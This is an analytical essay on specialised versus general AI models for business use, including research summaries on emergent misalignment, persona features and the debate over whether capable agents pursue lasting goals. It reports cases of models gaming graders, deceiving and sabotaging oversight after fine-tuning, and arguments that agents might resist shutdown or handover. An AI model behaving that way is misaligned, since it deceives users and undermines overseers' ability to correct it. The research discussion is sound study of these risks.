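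Sceptics doubt that success on the games is much evidence of ability at such work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, his first response to the result, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but asks how robust its ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and the best performance where answers are easy to verify. Dhar and colleagues found in 2025 that scores on earlier ARC tests poorly predicted which models people preferred or which did well at practical tasks such as extracting names from text. Their data predate ARC-AGI-3, which is closer to real work because it requires exploration and planning over many steps, though only tests on paid projects can show how close.

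Experience with GPT-6.2 Astra gives Marcus's view some support. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and tends to pursue what an automatic grader would score highly. This is one reviewer's judgement, based partly on other users' reports, but it matches the finding in *Where and What to Reward?* that practice on tasks with checkable answers does little for open-ended ones. A model can learn the hidden rules of a new game within a few dozen moves, with a clear signal when it wins, and still misread a two-line email from its manager, who may not notice the mistake until the wrong letter has gone out.

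## When a specialised system beats a general model

If an insurer worries that a general model will misread its emails, it could buy a system built only for insurance. Whether that system would do the work better depends partly on how its developer specialised it, and "specialised" can mean three different things.

A domain-trained model is trained from the start mainly on text or data from one field. A fine-tuned model is a general model that its developer has trained further for one field or task. Fine-tuning often involves distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's answers. A confined model is a general model whose instructions, tools and permissions limit it to one job. The estimator in the claims office could be a network trained only on photographs of roofs and repair bills, a general model trained further on old claims, or the same model that writes the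 letters, with its email tool switched off.

Specialised systems test whether breadth helps only if they were trained or fine-tuned for their domain. A general model that is only restricted to estimating roof prices keeps everything it learned about weather, builders and human dishonesty, so if it prices roofs well, its breadth may be part of the reason.

### How general models overtook early specialists

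The financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on a mixture of financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares BloombergGPT's published scores with those of GPT-4 and of small models trained for a single task. The table gives some of the results, out of 100, with GPT-4's best score on each task.

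| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of financial news and posts | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Answering a series of questions on financial reports | 76 | 43 | 61 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Identifying relations between named entities | 47 | no score | 56 |

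GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may explain this, so the comparison does not show the effect of breadth alone. The small models kept a clear lead in classifying headlines and extracting facts, but the best model at finding names depended heavily on its training data. It scored 83 after training on agreements similar to those in the test, and only 17 after training on general text.

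A general model also beat specialised systems in medicine. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, than the best specialised systems, including Google's Med-PaLM 2. The researchers got this result by improving the prompts, without adding medical expertise to them.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a more revealing comparison, between two of OpenAI's own systems. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI gave its general model o1 extra training on hard programming problems. The resulting system, o1-ioi, also followed a procedure that engineers had designed. It generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups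 and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

Specialisation raised o1's rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1,673 to 1,807 with the extra training, and to 2,214 with the full procedure. But at the IOI the specialised system scored only 213 points out of 600. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general successor with much more reinforcement learning and no hand-built procedure for programming. With the same limit of 50 submissions, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had developed its own version of one of the engineers' techniques, which was to write a slow but simple program to check the answers of a fast one.

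So specialising a model can improve it a great deal and still leave it worse than the next general model. Training in the speciality may still be necessary, because a general model like o3 was probably trained on a lot of programming too.

### Medicine, coding and science in 2026

Recent tests often compare a specialised model with both the general model it came from and the best general model available. The first comparison is better evidence of whether specialised training helps, but the second matters more to a buyer.

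*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on medical tasks and ranked them by win rate, which measures how often a model outscored the others. Most of the medical models did better than the general models they were built from. For example, on tasks with checkable answers, Google's Gemma 3 27B had a win rate of 0.461 and its medical version, MedGemma 27B, had 0.502. But the best general model on those tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had 0.663, while the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, had 0.598, slightly below the general model it was built from. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan-M3 clearly beat that general model, by 0.568 to 0.516, but GPT-5.2 led with 0.639. A hospital choosing among these models on quality alone would therefore have chosen a general one.

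Medical training also seems to help less as the underlying model improves. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), adapting a 7-billion-parameter model raised its win rate against a much larger general model from 9% to 31%, but the same technique made a 24-billion-parameter model worse. *MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models draw conclusions from groups of medical studies. MedGemma did better than Gemma when both relied on memory, but there was no significant difference once they could read the source material. Similarly, an insurance model that has memorised repair prices has little advantage over a general model that can look them up.

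Fine-tuning can even make a model worse in its specialty. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medically tuned version of Llama 3.1 did worse on medical jargon than the general version and was more overconfident.

A specialised coding system outscored every human contestant at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), scoring 535.4 out of 600 while the best contestant scored 498.27. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned NVIDIA's Nemotron models on solutions that general models had written. Their system worked on the problems during the contest, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. However, it had far more computing power than the contestants, using up to 760 graphics processors at once.

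On single attempts at the 2025 problems, however, the general model GLM-5.2 scored 66.0%. The best specialised Nemotron scored 59.4%, although it had learned from GLM-5.2's solutions. For the live contest, Ficek and colleagues compressed their model, which lowered its score on single attempts to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times as fast. The extra speed let it generate hundreds of candidate programs per problem, and the contest's scoring showed which ones worked. GLM-5.2 might have done as well with the same procedure. A claims office has no automatic judge for disputed claims, so it would be a mistake to trade accuracy for speed there.

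Specialisation helped the small Nemotron much more, raising its score from 21.7% to 48.5%. NVIDIA's own large general model scored 45.5%, with 55 billion parameters active at a time compared with the small model's 3 billion.

Results in science are mixed. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science models averaged 25.0%, but the two groups also differed in size and training. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), a specialist model with 14 billion parameters beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by an average of 4.8 points on questions that require several linked facts. Its lead grew from 3.8 points on questions with three links to 5.8 on those with five, because a lower error rate matters more in a longer chain. Gemini had not received the same kind of neuroscience training, and the paper acknowledges that similar training would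 probably improve a frontier model too.

### Where specialists keep their lead

Specialised systems are much harder to replace in protein-structure prediction and weather forecasting. AlphaFold computes the positions of a protein's atoms from the sequence of its building blocks. Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes the recent state of the atmosphere on a grid, computes the state six hours later, and repeats the step to forecast several days. A general language model can explain both subjects, but training on text about them does not teach it to do these calculations accurately.

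In high-volume classification, such as sorting millions of headlines or insurance photographs, the input and output have a fixed form, and the input contains nearly everything the system needs. Developers have many past examples with known answers and can measure errors precisely. No one has to negotiate, ask a follow-up question or decide what the task is.

But the specialist's advantage in sorting text is less secure, because language models can already interpret the input. The nine-point lead on headlines dates from 2023, and newer general models may well have closed it. The specialist's remaining advantages are mainly speed and price, which matter a great deal when a system does the same task ten million times.

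A specialised system might be well suited to estimating the cost of roof repairs from standard photographs, since the insurer can compare each estimate with the final bill. It is much less suited to disputed claims, because they come in many forms, the relevant facts may be missing from the file, and experts can disagree about the right answer.

### Small models inside agents

An agent can use more than one model. Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models should do most of the work inside agents. They define a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models below 10 billion parameters.

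"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" argues that much of an agent's work consists of repetitive subtasks, such as extracting a date, choosing a tool or filling in a form, and that the agent's instructions deliberately restrict the model to a small part of its ability. The surrounding software also needs each output in an exact format, and a small model can be fine-tuned to produce only that format. The paper estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

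A firm could make the change gradually. It would record its agent's calls to the large model, remove sensitive data, and group similar calls. Once a group had roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples of the large model's work, the firm could fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model on them and switch that subtask over to it.

Belcak and colleagues take seriously the objection that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, even in a narrow task. They answer that fine-tuning can make up the difference, and that agents break work into pieces too simple to need deep understanding. Their answer is plausible for finding a policy number, but less so for reading a claimant's letter, where a single sentence may change the whole case.

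They concede that the outcome is uncertain on the other objection, that large models benefit from shared infrastructure. A provider can keep a general model busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a specialised model may sit idle between jobs and still need staff to maintain it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) builds the same advantage into its economic model, in which firms share one adaptable AI model and avoid the cost of developing their own.

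Their employer, Nvidia, also has a stake in the argument, since it makes two of the small-model families they cite as evidence. But their estimate of running costs follows largely from the models' size.

### Routing between models

Routing means sending each request to a suitable model. A general model can manage the case and call specialists as tools, as when the insurer's agent sends photographs to a roof estimator. Alternatively, a small model can try first and pass what it cannot handle to a larger one. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and reserving large ones for complicated reasoning, very long documents and judgements that affect safety.

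Suppose the small model costs $0.002 a task and the large one $0.02. If the small model tries every task and hands 20% of them to the large one, the average cost is $0.002 + 0.2 × $0.02, or $0.006 a task, which is 70% less than using the large model for everything. If it has to hand over more than 90%, using both models costs more than using the large one alone.

The saving also depends on the small model detecting its own errors. If it gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the system does not pass the question to the large model, so the overconfidence of the medically tuned Llama would matter in practice.

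### When a specialised model pays for itself

At the same invented prices, a specialised model costs $50,000 to build and $0.002 a task to run, while a general model costs $0.02 a task. The specialised model saves $0.018 a task, so it pays for itself after $50,000/$0.018, or about 2.8 million tasks. The insurer's fifty offices together handle 2.6 million claims a year, so an estimator that priced every claim would pay for itself in about 13 months.

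This assumes that the general model's price stays the same. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the general model's price would fall from $0.02 to about $0.0015 in one year, below the specialised model's $0.002. Unless someone rebuilds the specialised model, it stops saving money after about 11 months, and the insurer should switch to the general one.

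The savings also shrink as the general model's price falls. If that price falls steadily by a factor of g a year, it reaches $0.002, where the savings stop, after T = ln 10/ln g years. By then, a firm with V tasks a year has saved a total of V × (0.018/ln g − 0.002T) dollars. Setting this equal to $50,000 gives the volume the firm needs.

| Yearly fall in the general model's price | Time until it costs $0.002 a task | Volume needed to recover $50,000 |
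|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 2.8 million tasks in total |
| 4.7-fold | 18 months | 5.8 million tasks a year |
| 13-fold | 11 months | 9.6 million tasks a year |
| 75-fold | 6 months | 16 million tasks a year |

The insurer's 2.6 million claims a year are too few to justify a specialised model in any of the three cases where the price falls. Which row applies depends on how new the ability is. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. General models have done routine classification for years, so its price probably falls at closer to the slower rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate, of 5- to 10-fold a year. A specialised model is therefore a better investment for an old, stable task than for one that general models have only just learned.

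The result changes if the specialised model gets cheaper too. Its owner can fine-tune a newer small model on the data already collected. If the running costs of both models fall 13-fold, the specialised one still costs a tenth as much, but the saving per task drops from $0.018 to about $0.0014. A second $50,000 model would then need about 36 million tasks to pay for itself. If the cost of building it also fell 13-fold, to about $3,800, it would again need only 2.8 million tasks. Computing for training may well get cheaper that quickly, but labelling difficult claims and testing the new model still take people's time.

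Small differences in accuracy can outweigh all of this. If the specialised model makes one extra mistake in every thousand tasks and each mistake costs $20 to fix, the extra mistakes cost $0.02 a task, which is more than the original saving. If it makes one fewer mistake per thousand, it is worth using even if it costs as much as the general model.

### One agent or a team

A firm can also divide the work among several agents, each with its own role. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and a program combined their results. In the second, a coordinating agent directed the others. In the third, the agents discussed the task among themselves, and the fourth combined direction with discussion. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, with the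 same tools and prompts and comparable computing budgets. The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst team designs.

| Work | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
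| Work in a computer terminal | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied enormously between tasks. Financial analysis divides naturally. One agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator combines what they found. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The computing budget was limited, so the messages between agents left too little for planning.

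Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the best team improved on a single agent at office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and coordinated teams did worse than a single agent at terminal tasks, where it succeeded 34% of the time. Their full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. Still, if better models raise single-agent success rates, teams should become less useful for the same tasks, though firms may then give them harder ones.

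Team size has limits too. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) compared teams of different numbers of agents building web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and in larger teams coordination overhead grew faster than the gains. Total token use kept rising with team size, so a team of eight was not necessarily the cheapest.

The same model can fill separate roles. Kim and colleagues tested each design with one model at a time, so the news reader and the filings researcher were copies of the same general model with different assignments. Dividing the work produced the 81% gain without any specialised training.

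Confining a general model to one domain can also help a single agent. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models in set-ups made for one domain and in a general set-up that covered several. Most did 10 to 30% worse in the general one. An insurer may therefore get better work by running an estimator, a fraud checker and a letter writer on the same general model, each with only the tools it needs, than by giving one agent every tool. The insurer can later replace the estimator with a small specialised model if there are enough claims to justify the cost.

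## How far AI workers resemble persons

Character, persistent goals and continuity from one job to the next separate a person-like agent from a system that is only broad and autonomous. An insurer that runs its estimator, fraud checker and letter writer on one general model gets the same underlying character in all three. Current models have a great deal of character but little continuity, and researchers disagree about whether they have persistent goals.

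### How a language model acquires a character

*The Persona Selection Model*, a paper by Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), traces the character of AI assistants to the first stage of training. It explains that a model predicts the next words of a novel or a forum argument better if it represents what the people in the text believe and want. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and a plausible continuation has to reflect his dilemma. After training on a vast number of such texts, the model can write in the voice of many characters, or personas, including real people, invented ones and the AI systems of science fiction.

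The developer then gives the model a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant". Even a base model continues this fairly helpfully, because such a text is likely to continue with helpful answers. In post-training, the developer rewards helpful and accurate replies and discourages harmful ones. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly selects and refines a persona the model could already produce.

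Some odd behaviour fits this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, which no developer would have trained it to do. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse when it did, so an employer may get some human weaknesses along with the human manner. Marks and colleagues also cite work that found a direction in the networks' internal activity with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful human professionals. The same direction already exists in the base models.

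They are unsure how complete the account is, because goal-directed behaviour can also arise without a persona. A network can learn chess by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text. They expect that much more post-training could allow more of this behaviour to develop outside the persona, although they noticed no such change during 2025. Developers already use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining in some coding agents, so the likeness to a human character could weaken in the systems that do the most work.

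Developers also choose much of an AI worker's character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-access models, and Anthropic uses it in training. The document applies terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" to Claude, partly because Anthropic expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules, comparing Claude to an experienced senior professional, and accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate.

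One of Anthropic's reasons for giving Claude a character is that training on a narrow rule might change how Claude sees itself. If Claude were taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not serve the person, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not fully apply to some of the company's models for specialised uses, which suggests that Anthropic does not think every AI worker needs this character.

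The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects to describing Claude as an entity with judgement and a sense of self. It argues that whether a model can approximate human judgement in narrow cases is a separate question from whether anyone should describe it as exercising judgement. An insurer can accept this and still find the persona useful for predicting what the system will do. But a considerate letter does not show that someone in the claims office can take responsibility for it.

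### One narrow lesson with broad effects

A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues is the best-known evidence that narrow training can change a model's whole character. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. When asked about things unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or expressed a wish to harm people. They called this emergent misalignment.

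A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fitted human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. By this measure, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and the effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

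One possible explanation is persona selection, in which training on an answer makes the model more like the sort of character who would give it. In an invented example, the model starts with a 99% weight on a conscientious programmer, who hides a flaw in 2% of programs, and a 1% weight on a malicious one, who does so in 80%. By Bayes' rule, training on one program with a hidden flaw raises the weight on the malicious programmer to 29%, and a second raises it to 94%. If a teacher had asked for the flaws, both characters would have supplied them equally often, and the weight on the malicious one would have stayed at 1%.

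Real training is much messier. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, GPT-4o still gave acceptable, or at least not clearly misaligned, answers most of the time. Marks and colleagues themselves think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning as only updating on evidence.

Later experiments support parts of the explanation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning had a similar effect, even though a reward carries far less information than a written example. The researchers also found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity in the model that is normally strong when the text quotes morally questionable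 characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text most closely tied to persona features in four open models. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

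Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the character in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model identical answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded the patterns that distinguished its internal activity in the two cases. When he blocked these patterns during fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random patterns of the same size had no effect. When he added the patterns to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

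This is good evidence that the patterns play a causal role, but blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could teach that behaviour without the side effect. Nadaf's results with code differ from the original results. Between 1.8 and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0% after training on the educational version. The control that best supports the persona explanation therefore didn't produce the expected result in this model's answers, although the first training step showed a small difference in the expected direction.

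### How common the effect is, and what it means for narrow tools

The effect varies widely between models and datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both of their training runs on insecure code. Training on bad advice affects smaller models too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 32-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice and never after training on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after bad medical advice, 34.5% after risky financial advice and 27.3% after advice on extreme sports.

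The kind of misbehaviour also depends on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier work finding that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. The paper describes the reason for such broad generalisation as unsettled.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it was highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. When they controlled for the length of the answers, most of the apparent rapid return to good behaviour disappeared. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's hopeful finding that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

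An insurer that makes a narrow tool by fine-tuning a general model risks changing the model's character. If the insurer's old files contain thousands of letters that rejected valid claims with misleading reasons, a model trained on them to write letters could learn to be a character that cheats people, and the same character might appear when a claimant asks it about something else. A network trained only on photographs and repair bills has no human persona to change, and a general model confined to one job by its instructions and permissions keeps the character its developer gave it.

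Most office data is probably much less dangerous than the data in these experiments, which researchers had made consistently bad. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found broad misalignment from ordinary human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Another of their tests raises a more realistic worry. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly malicious, but it deceived more and was more likely to sabotage oversight. For a firm, that could be worse than a model that praises dictators, because nobody would notice it in an ordinary conversation.

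Stopping the training earlier can help. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before its general behaviour measurably changed. But to know when to stop, the insurer has to test for such changes, including on subjects outside insurance. An estimator that can output only a price has few ways to express a changed character. A model that writes letters has many more, and an agent with access to the payment system could do serious damage.

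### Whether a capable system has to want anything

A persona can have a stable manner without pursuing any aim for long. Eric Drexler, who published a model of AI services in 2019, argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that capable AI systems neither need lasting aims of their own nor acquire them by default. He starts with how evolution produced animals' drives. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so all animal abilities evolved in the service of survival and reproduction. Machine learning selects parameters that do well on training tasks, and developers select designs that people find useful. Neither process rewards a particular system for continuing to exist.

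Drexler says AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. Such a system can represent goals, reason about them and act on them without having a goal that organises everything it does. For example, training a system to win a game does not teach it to want to play often, or at all.

Drexler allows for exceptions. Models learn from text by people who want to survive and gain power, and some contexts can bring out those patterns. Reinforcement learning, economic pressure and designs that deliberately maintain a goal can also produce goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. He calls this contingent agency, because it results from choices that people can change. Maarten Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* defends a similar distinction between the fixed drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, context-dependent targets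 of software.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for a much closer link between ability and wanting in a 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. He defines wanting by behaviour alone. A system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, they might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

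Long tasks run into many problems that no plan anticipates. A system that changed its target whenever something went wrong would rarely finish a long task, so success requires returning to the same target. Soares concludes that succeeding at long tasks is nearly the same as wanting things, in the sense of continuing to pursue a target despite setbacks.

He also claims, with less argument, that the target does not have to be the one developers intended. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and the admiration of friends, and then invented birth control. An AI trained on long tasks might similarly pursue something that only accompanied success in training. It would by then be very good at removing obstacles, including a person trying to shut it down.

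The two positions overlap more than their titles suggest. If an agent waits three days for a roofer's quote, follows up twice and then settles the claim, it wants to settle the claim in Soares's sense of "wants", and Drexler would call its behaviour responsive agency. Soares and Drexler disagree about whether the agent's goal outlasts the instruction and whether it is the goal that someone assigned.

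A critic in the discussion of Soares's post argued that if a system finds good strategies for X when asked for X, and equally good strategies for Y when asked for Y, its user controls what it "wants" by changing the request. The arguments about danger assume a system whose wants people cannot control or test. Others answered that the whole system matters, because a scaffold can pursue a goal persistently even if the model inside it has none, as with Scientist AI run in a loop.

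### What would separate the two views

Drexler's and Soares's views both allow for success at long tasks, so that success alone cannot decide between them. A better test would change the goal halfway. The directors could give an agent a month of claims to settle, then after two weeks tell it to stop and hand the open files to people. If Drexler is right about the default, the agent should drop the old goal as readily as it took it up, however good it is at long tasks. If Soares is right, the more capable agents are, the more they should keep pursuing some target that was not in the new instruction and treat the handover as a problem to get around.

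Resistance in one test would not be enough to support Soares, because the agent might be imitating a proud employee from its training text. The test would need to cover different personas, unrelated jobs and models with different amounts of training on long tasks. If the resistance disappeared when the persona changed, that would fit Drexler's account of imitation. If agents pursued the same unrequested goal across personas and jobs, and did so more strongly as models got better at long tasks, that would be strong evidence for Soares. Reinforcement learning could still cause this pattern without the pattern being inevitable, so Drexler might defend his broader position by attributing it to bad training. A firm that bought such an agent would have the same problem under either explanation.

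One commenter on Soares's post gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred to a randomly chosen bookshop novel at least half the time. He also expected that AI could do long tasks without having general goals that carry over between situations. Another commenter replied that the disagreement was about what "tool-like" means, and that nobody had said how to measure it.

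An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that training can give a model preferences that appear even when it is not writing the Assistant's replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user flips a coin to decide between a harmless probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water. When heads meant the harmless problem, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. In variants of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about even odds. The result counts against the idea that post-trained models have no preferences until someone gives the Assistant a role. But it is weak evidence for the lasting targets that Soares describes, because the model did not plan or overcome any obstacle, and a learned tendency to steer away from harmful text would explain the result.

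One observer of the debate listed three ways to avoid the danger even if Soares is right about long tasks. First, besides wanting to finish its task, a system could want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override the task. Second, its desire to finish the task could be of a kind that does not lead it to undermine people. Third, developers could keep people in the loop and not build such systems. Anthropic's constitution is a bet on the first. Drexler prefers a version of the third, in which people still choose among the plans that AI systems propose.

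### Memory files, long contexts and retraining

Drexler also distinguishes continuity of knowledge from continuity of a self. Copies of a system can share what they learn through updates, as cars in a fleet do, even if no single copy lasts. Employers mainly need continuity of knowledge, though even that is hard to provide in 2026.

Once a developer releases a model, its parameters, or weights, stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that this is partly a safeguard. If every conversation changed the weights, hostile users could teach the model to be racist, and enough changes by well-meaning users could erase its earlier training. The experiments on insecure code give another reason for caution, because a model that kept learning from one narrow job would be undergoing continual narrow fine-tuning.

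Firms use three substitutes for learning on the job, and they work quite differently from an employee's experience.

| Way of carrying experience forward | What changes | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text in front of the model | Until the session ends or someone trims the text | Cost, and poor use of long, tangled material |
| Memory file | Notes outside the model | Until someone deletes them | The right note has to reach the model at the right time |
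| Retraining | The weights | Until the next version | Slow, and may damage other skills |
| An employee's practice | Knowledge, habits and perception | Often years | The employee can forget or leave |

Suppose an AI employee settles fifty claims a week, works fifty weeks and writes a 200-token note on each claim. After a year it has 2,500 notes, or 500,000 tokens. Reading all of them before each new claim would take 25 million tokens a week. Reading only the ten most relevant would take 100,000, but the system would then depend on a search to find them. The search might miss a note on moss and old roofs because the new file describes "green patches". An experienced adjuster would not have to look anything up, because past claims would have changed how they see the roof.

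*Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* defines an effective continual learner as an agent that keeps changing in lasting ways while in use, learns new skills efficiently from those changes, and does not forget old ones. A very long context counts as a weak form of continual learning. LLM agents seem to have little or no ability to learn as a new employee does, by drawing a general lesson from a few cases and applying it repeatedly.

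*Continual Learning Bench*, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, tests whether AI systems improve with experience. Its tasks come from six fields, including software engineering, database queries and forecasting disease outbreaks. The tasks in a series share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, that a system can discover only by remembering earlier tasks. The score measures only improvement from experience, not what a model could do at the start. Agents often read too much into what they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned. Systems built to manage memory did worse than models that simply kept the earlier work in their context.

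That last result counts against the claim, made by firms that sell memory, that it is what AI employees lack. It suggests that a system can still choose and store notes without learning from them, though it does not show that memory is useless, since the simple method also carries information forward. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes the effect in ordinary firms, where someone corrects a mistake, patches the instructions and closes the ticket. The same kind of mistake later returns, so the system may be no better after 500 days than on its first.

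In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, notes that developers pay an industry to build simulated workplaces where models practise using web browsers and Excel in advance. People do not have to rehearse every program they might need. He concludes that either models will soon learn such things on the job, which would make the practice pointless, or human-level AI is not close. This choice is a little too stark, because a model can need advance training in common skills and still learn a firm's peculiarities later. Models that work out the rules of an unfamiliar game within one session already do some of this later learning. No model has yet been shown to build up such lessons over years of work.

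### Workers that can be copied, merged and stopped

An AI worker with perfect memory and a stable character would still differ from an employee, because its owner could copy it. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a company where AI systems hold every job, including the manager's, and can do almost anything a person can. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

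The advantage of copying AI workers is clearest in training. Suppose it costs $10 million to give an AI deep knowledge of insurance law. Spread over 20,000 copies, that is $500 each, far less than one person's legal education. A firm could give every AI worker expertise that it could never afford to teach its human staff. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. In Patel's example, copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer. Thinking time on the largest decisions becomes expensive. Patel suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central copy.

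The central copy would also merge what the others learn, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. This step goes further beyond current systems than any other in the essay. An insurer can collect its agents' notes today and pay for a retrained model later, but agents often fail to reuse their own experience, so they are unlikely to absorb everyone else's without loss. Copying and stopping agents require no such advance. After a storm, the insurer can run 200 copies of its AI adjuster instead of twenty and shut down the extra ones when the claims run out, much like the short-lived "spurs" in Hanson's economy of emulated people.

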